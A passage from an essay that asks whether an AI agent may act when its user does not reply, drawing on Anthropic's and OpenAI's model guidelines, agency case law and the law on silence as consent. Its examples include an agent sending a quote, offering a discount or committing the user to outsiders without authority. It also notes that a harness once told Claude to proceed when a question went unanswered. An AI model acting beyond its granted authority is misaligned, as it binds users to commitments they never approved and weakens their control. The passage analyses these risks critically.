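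A permission with a fixed expiry date can lapse while the user is away. If Anna's permission to move internal meetings ends on Friday and she flies on Saturday, the agent loses its authority just when it needs it. It would be better to link the permission to the trip, so that it ends when she returns, and to ask her before she leaves whether to renew it.

The agent could also require more evidence before it takes actions that would do serious harm if they were wrong. Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest separate confidence thresholds for different users and types of data, but they tested only thresholds that applied to everyone. This remedy has a practical limit, as the table of approvals shows. In a few months, an agent might collect 17 approvals for moving internal meetings, but it will never collect 299 for deleting a customer database. Past approvals cannot provide enough evidence for rare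 and serious actions, so the agent needs an explicit instruction that covers the case.

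## Written rules: developers' guidelines and the law of agency

Even a careful user cannot leave an instruction for every case, so developers have written general guidance on how their models should act in the rest. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models. OpenAI's equivalent for its GPT models is the *Model Spec*, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because ships' masters and carriers often could not reach the people whose goods they held.

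Suppose a client has asked Anna for a price quote by five o'clock on Thursday. That morning, she told her agent to prepare it. At four, the agent messages her to ask whether to send it, and by ten to five she has not replied. Neither sending the quote nor missing the deadline can be undone.

### Anthropic: judgment about when to pause

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It wants Claude to reduce that waste by finding a way to ask someone its question, or by making choices that are clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It also wants Claude to be especially cautious about destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and should not take high-stakes actions that they have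 prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

Under this guidance, Anna's agent should use the time before five to finish the quote, check the figures, save the email as a draft and try to reach her by phone. It is less clear whether the agent should then send the email. Sending a quote destroys nothing, but it may commit Anna to a price. To apply the test of what she would prohibit if asked, Claude must predict her answer. It may be confident that she would not object, but it must still decide whether "prepare the quote" included sending it.

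The answer is clearer if Anna requires confirmation for all outgoing mail. Anthropic lists a confirmation step that causes delay among the obstacles Claude will meet in long tasks. It warns Claude not to talk itself into believing that such a safeguard does not apply, and would rather Claude report that it could not complete the task.

Anthropic deliberately leaves room for judgment, which it generally prefers to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. But it says clear rules make more sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The last condition could easily apply here. If a client knows that Anna's agent will commit her to a deal when a deadline is close, the client can wait until she is on a plane and then demand an answer within the hour. By Anthropic's own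 criteria, there is a good case for a firm rule that an unanswered permission request never entitles an agent to make commitments to outsiders.

### OpenAI: an agreed scope

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two principles that the company added to its Model Spec in September 2025. Under the first, a model may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on the permitted actions, subgoals and costs, like a consultant working under a contract. Under the second, it should minimise irreversible actions, disclose them and cause as little disruption as possible.

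Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the 2026 version about a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It must not exceed these limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

If Anna's instruction did not include sending the quote, her agent must therefore not send it, however useful that would be. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the 2026 version under which the model may help users consider what they would want on reflection, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. OpenAI wrote this about cases such as an angry email that the user might regret, but the same reasoning applies to a quote that Anna would probably approve.

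However, the agreement can be implicit, which leaves the model with some of the same uncertainty. If Anna's agent has sent every quote it prepared this year, with her knowledge, "prepare the quote" may include sending it. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use judgment where instructions do not explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

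An agent can deal with a missing detail more easily than with missing permission. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example in which a model comparing job offers may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the user correct them. This works well for a comparison that only the user reads. But if Anna's agent guesses a delivery date in an email to the client, she may see the guess only after the client has relied on it.

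| Anna's earlier instruction | Anthropic's guidance | OpenAI's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| "Prepare the quote" | Keep working and try to reach her; sending depends on what she authorised and what is at stake | Do not send, unless she has implicitly agreed to it |
| "Send the quote by five", with one detail missing | Sending is authorised; judge how much harm a wrong detail could do | Fill in the detail if the effects are acceptable, and disclose the assumption |
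| "Send nothing without my approval" | Do not send | Do not send |

Neither company specifies how long a user must be silent before the agent may act. Both favor reversible steps, but this helps little when sending and waiting are both hard to reverse. The agent could ask the client for an extension, but that would also be a message in Anna's name, and she may not want the client to know she is behind.

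OpenAI also moved its rule on side effects from the "root" level, where nobody can override it in a conversation, to the user level, where the user can. thezvi regrets the change, though he also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A user has to override the rule explicitly, so Anna could tell her agent to accept irreversible steps, but the agent could not infer her permission from her failure to reply.

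Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. The program around a model can also lead it to act differently. When a question in Claude Code expired in July 2026, Anthropic's own program sent the model an instruction to proceed.

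### What the law allows an agent who cannot reach the principal

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, with that person's consent and subject to their control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarizes US law on agency, and courts often follow it. Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct express or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The standard is how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives when deciding how to act.

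A human assistant could therefore send Anna's quote without an answer if "prepare the quote" reasonably meant "prepare and send it" in that office. The assistant would have to reinterpret the instruction at ten to five, considering anything learned since the morning. If the supplier had raised its prices at noon, the instruction might no longer cover sending the old figure.

This standard gives the agent some latitude, but under section 2.01 the agent's belief about what the principal wants must accord with something the principal has said or done. An assistant who is 95% sure that Anna would approve a discount, but has no instruction or past practice to support that belief, has no actual authority to offer one.

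Silence can sometimes be part of that past practice. Under a comment in the Restatement, silence is a sign of assent when a reasonable person would speak up to correct the impression it gives. If Anna has watched her assistant send ten quotes without asking her and has never objected, the assistant can reasonably infer that she accepts this. She knew about those quotes, but she may not have read the message it sent this afternoon, so her failure to answer it adds little evidence of assent.

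English law also recognises agency of necessity, under which an agent can gain authority from an emergency. In *The Choko Star* (1990), a case about whether a ship's master could make a salvage contract for the owners of the cargo, Lord Justice Slade required four conditions:

1. The action is necessary.
2. It is not reasonably practicable to communicate with the owners or obtain their instructions.
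3. The agent acts in good faith in the owners' interests.
4. The particular contract is reasonable.

Courts have applied such conditions strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a strike delayed a consignment of tomatoes, and the railway company sold them locally because they were going bad. The company had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), London fur merchants held furs for a buyer in German-occupied Romania. They sold the furs, and the buyer sued after the war. Although the merchants could not have reached the buyer, they lost because the furs would have kept in storage and the judge found that they had not acted in good faith.

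*Sachs v Miklos* (1948) is closer to the case of a user who does not reply. A man stored his furniture in someone else's house without charge. When the householder wanted the space, she wrote to him, got no reply and had the furniture auctioned. The Court of Appeal held the sale wrongful because there was no emergency. Whether her letters had reached him affected how much compensation he could claim, but not whether the sale was lawful.

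The House of Lords was more favourable to salvors in *The Winson* (1981), ruling that a cargo owner had to repay their storage charges. The salvors had taken wheat off a stranded ship and paid to store it under cover, while the owner, who knew about the wheat, gave no instructions. The decision was based mainly on the duties of someone who looks after another person's goods, so it is not a direct exception to the rule in *Sachs*. But the two outcomes suggest that an agent takes less legal risk by preserving the principal's property than by disposing of it.

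By these standards, Anna's agent could not rely on necessity. She may be reachable by phone, and the possible loss of a sale is an ordinary business risk. Section 47 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency is somewhat more permissive. It lets an agent who cannot reach the principal do what seems reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss, but only in an unforeseen situation that the principal's instructions do not cover. Anna knew about the deadline in the morning, so it was hardly unforeseen.

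### When silence counts as acceptance

In contract law, silence generally does not count as accepting an offer. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle wrote to his nephew offering £30 15s for a horse and saying he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew did not reply, but he told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of a sale. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued the auctioneer. The uncle lost because he had never owned the horse. The nephew had apparently wanted to sell it to him but had not told him so, and the uncle had no right to make him write back to avoid a sale.

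The Restatement (Second) of Contracts lists the exceptions in section 69. Silence accepts an offer when someone:

- takes the benefit of services despite a reasonable chance to reject them, with reason to know that the other side expects payment;
- has been given reason to understand that silence will count as acceptance, and intends to accept by staying silent;
- ought to give notice of a refusal, because of earlier dealings or for some other reason.

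Under the second exception, the person making the offer can say that silence will count as acceptance, but it counts only if the other person intends to accept by staying silent. Someone who ignores the offer or is still undecided has not accepted it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. Article 4 defines consent to the use of personal data as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The preamble excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered a lottery website with a pre-ticked box allowing cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether the user had read the accompanying information or even noticed the box.

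A company may still use a silent person's data if it has another legal ground under Article 6, such as performing a contract with that person. An agent's developer could likewise have a good reason to let the agent act without an answer, but should not record that reason as the user's consent.

### The argument that a silent user has consented

Suppose Anna's agent had written at four, "I will send the quote at five unless you object." One could then argue:

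1. Anna saw the message.
2. She knew that silence would mean yes.
3. She could easily have objected.
4. She had enough time to do so.
5. She did not object, so she consented.

The first premise is that the user saw the message. The agent can usually confirm only that it sent the message or that a phone displayed it, and silence makes it less likely that the user saw it. Suppose Anna sees 90 of every 100 messages from the agent in time and replies to 80% of those she sees. She leaves 28 unanswered, and she saw 18 of those, or 64%. If she replies to 95% of the messages she sees, she saw only 31% of the unanswered ones. The premise is therefore weakest for users who normally reply.

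**She knew what silence would mean.** The new wording makes this clear to anyone who reads it, but the agent's original question, "Shall I send it?", does not. Most people would expect an assistant who asks this to wait for an answer, so Anna might stay silent because she does not want the quote sent. Users who have never heard of a product's timer also don't know what their silence would mean.

Objecting may take Anna more effort than one tap on her phone, because she may first need to read a ten-page quote to know whether she objects. If her agents send 20 such notices a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, she spends ten minutes a day preventing things she never asked for. Her agents would have made her responsible for stopping them, much as the uncle tried to make his nephew responsible for refusing the sale.

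**Anna had enough time.** An hour is plenty for someone at her desk, but it is short for email, since about half of the replies in the Yahoo Mail study by Kooti and colleagues took longer than 47 minutes. The agent could have asked in the morning, when Anna gave it the task. An agent that waits until shortly before a deadline to ask should not use the lack of time to justify acting without an answer.

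Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the agent was also entitled to make silence count as a yes. A chairman who asks a board for objections has this power because the members accept his role in running the meeting. Anna's agent works for her, and nothing in that relationship lets it oblige her to respond.

Some organisations do accept notices of this kind from subordinates. In the US Navy, an officer can tell a superior that they will take an action "unless otherwise directed", and then take it if no order arrives. This is a fair objection to the claim that an agent can never set such a rule. But the officer normally already has the authority to act, the message gives the superior a chance to intervene, and both of them know the practice. If Anna had agreed to a similar practice for routine quotes, and had opened the agent's message in time, the agent could reasonably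 send the quote.

### Instructions given in advance

In that case, the agent's authority comes from the practice Anna agreed to, not from her silence. An instruction that morning, such as "If I don't answer by half past four, send the standard quote", would have had the same effect, and the agent would not have needed to know why she was silent.

The English Court of Appeal drew a similar distinction in *Re Selectmove* (1995). It suggested, without deciding the point, that a person might accept an offer by staying silent if they had proposed that arrangement themselves, because they would have undertaken to speak up if they didn't want the agreement. If the nephew had told his uncle, "If you hear nothing by Friday, the horse is yours," he would have had little reason to complain about having to write to stop the sale.

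An advance instruction still has limits. OpenAI gives the example of a user who lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of under $5,000 without asking. Clubic reports that the model must stop if the supplier's bank details change, because this is a common sign of fraud. Even if the amount is within the limit, the user presumably did not mean to approve payments to a stranger's account. The agent has to check for such changes before paying, particularly when the user is not there to correct it.

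The user's absence may itself be such a change, because Anna may be seriously ill or dead. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's actual authority ends when the agent has notice of the principal's death or loss of capacity. An hour of silence is not notice of either, but if someone who normally replies every day had been silent for two weeks, a human assistant would make enquiries before sending more quotes. A standing instruction to a software agent should therefore limit how long the agent can act without hearing from the user.

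### Where the comparison with human agents fails

A software agent is not an agent in the legal sense. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer for the chatbot's wrong information about fares.

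This could leave Anna with less protection than she would have with a human assistant. If a human assistant offers a client an unauthorised discount, the offer generally does not bind Anna unless her words or conduct gave the client reason to think the assistant had authority, or she later approves it. She may also be able to recover her losses from the assistant. If her software sends the same offer, a court may treat it as her own message. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form contracts even if nobody knew about or reviewed their actions. Whether Anna could recover her loss from the developer would depend on other law and the terms of service.

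The legal standard of a reasonable agent also depends on knowledge that software may lack. A human assistant who has worked with Anna for years may know that she never gives this client a discount, although nobody has written it down. A model may have only a few messages to go on, and outsiders can write some of them to mislead it. Many users also share the same model, so one that wrongly takes "prepare" to mean "send" could make the same mistake for thousands of people on the same afternoon, whereas a human assistant's misreading affects one employer.

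A human assistant normally takes instructions from one employer. Anna's agent also follows rules from the company that developed the model and from any business that built a product on it. Anthropic counts itself, these businesses and the users among Claude's principals. If such a business has told the agent to continue after a minute of silence, the agent has the business's authority to continue but may not have Anna's.

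Some differences between software and human agents should raise the standard for software acting without an answer. The merchants in *Prager* could not get a letter to Romania, but Anna's agent can try her phone, her email and a colleague within seconds. It can also prepare the quote as soon as she asks and ask her its question at nine in the morning, while she is still at her desk.
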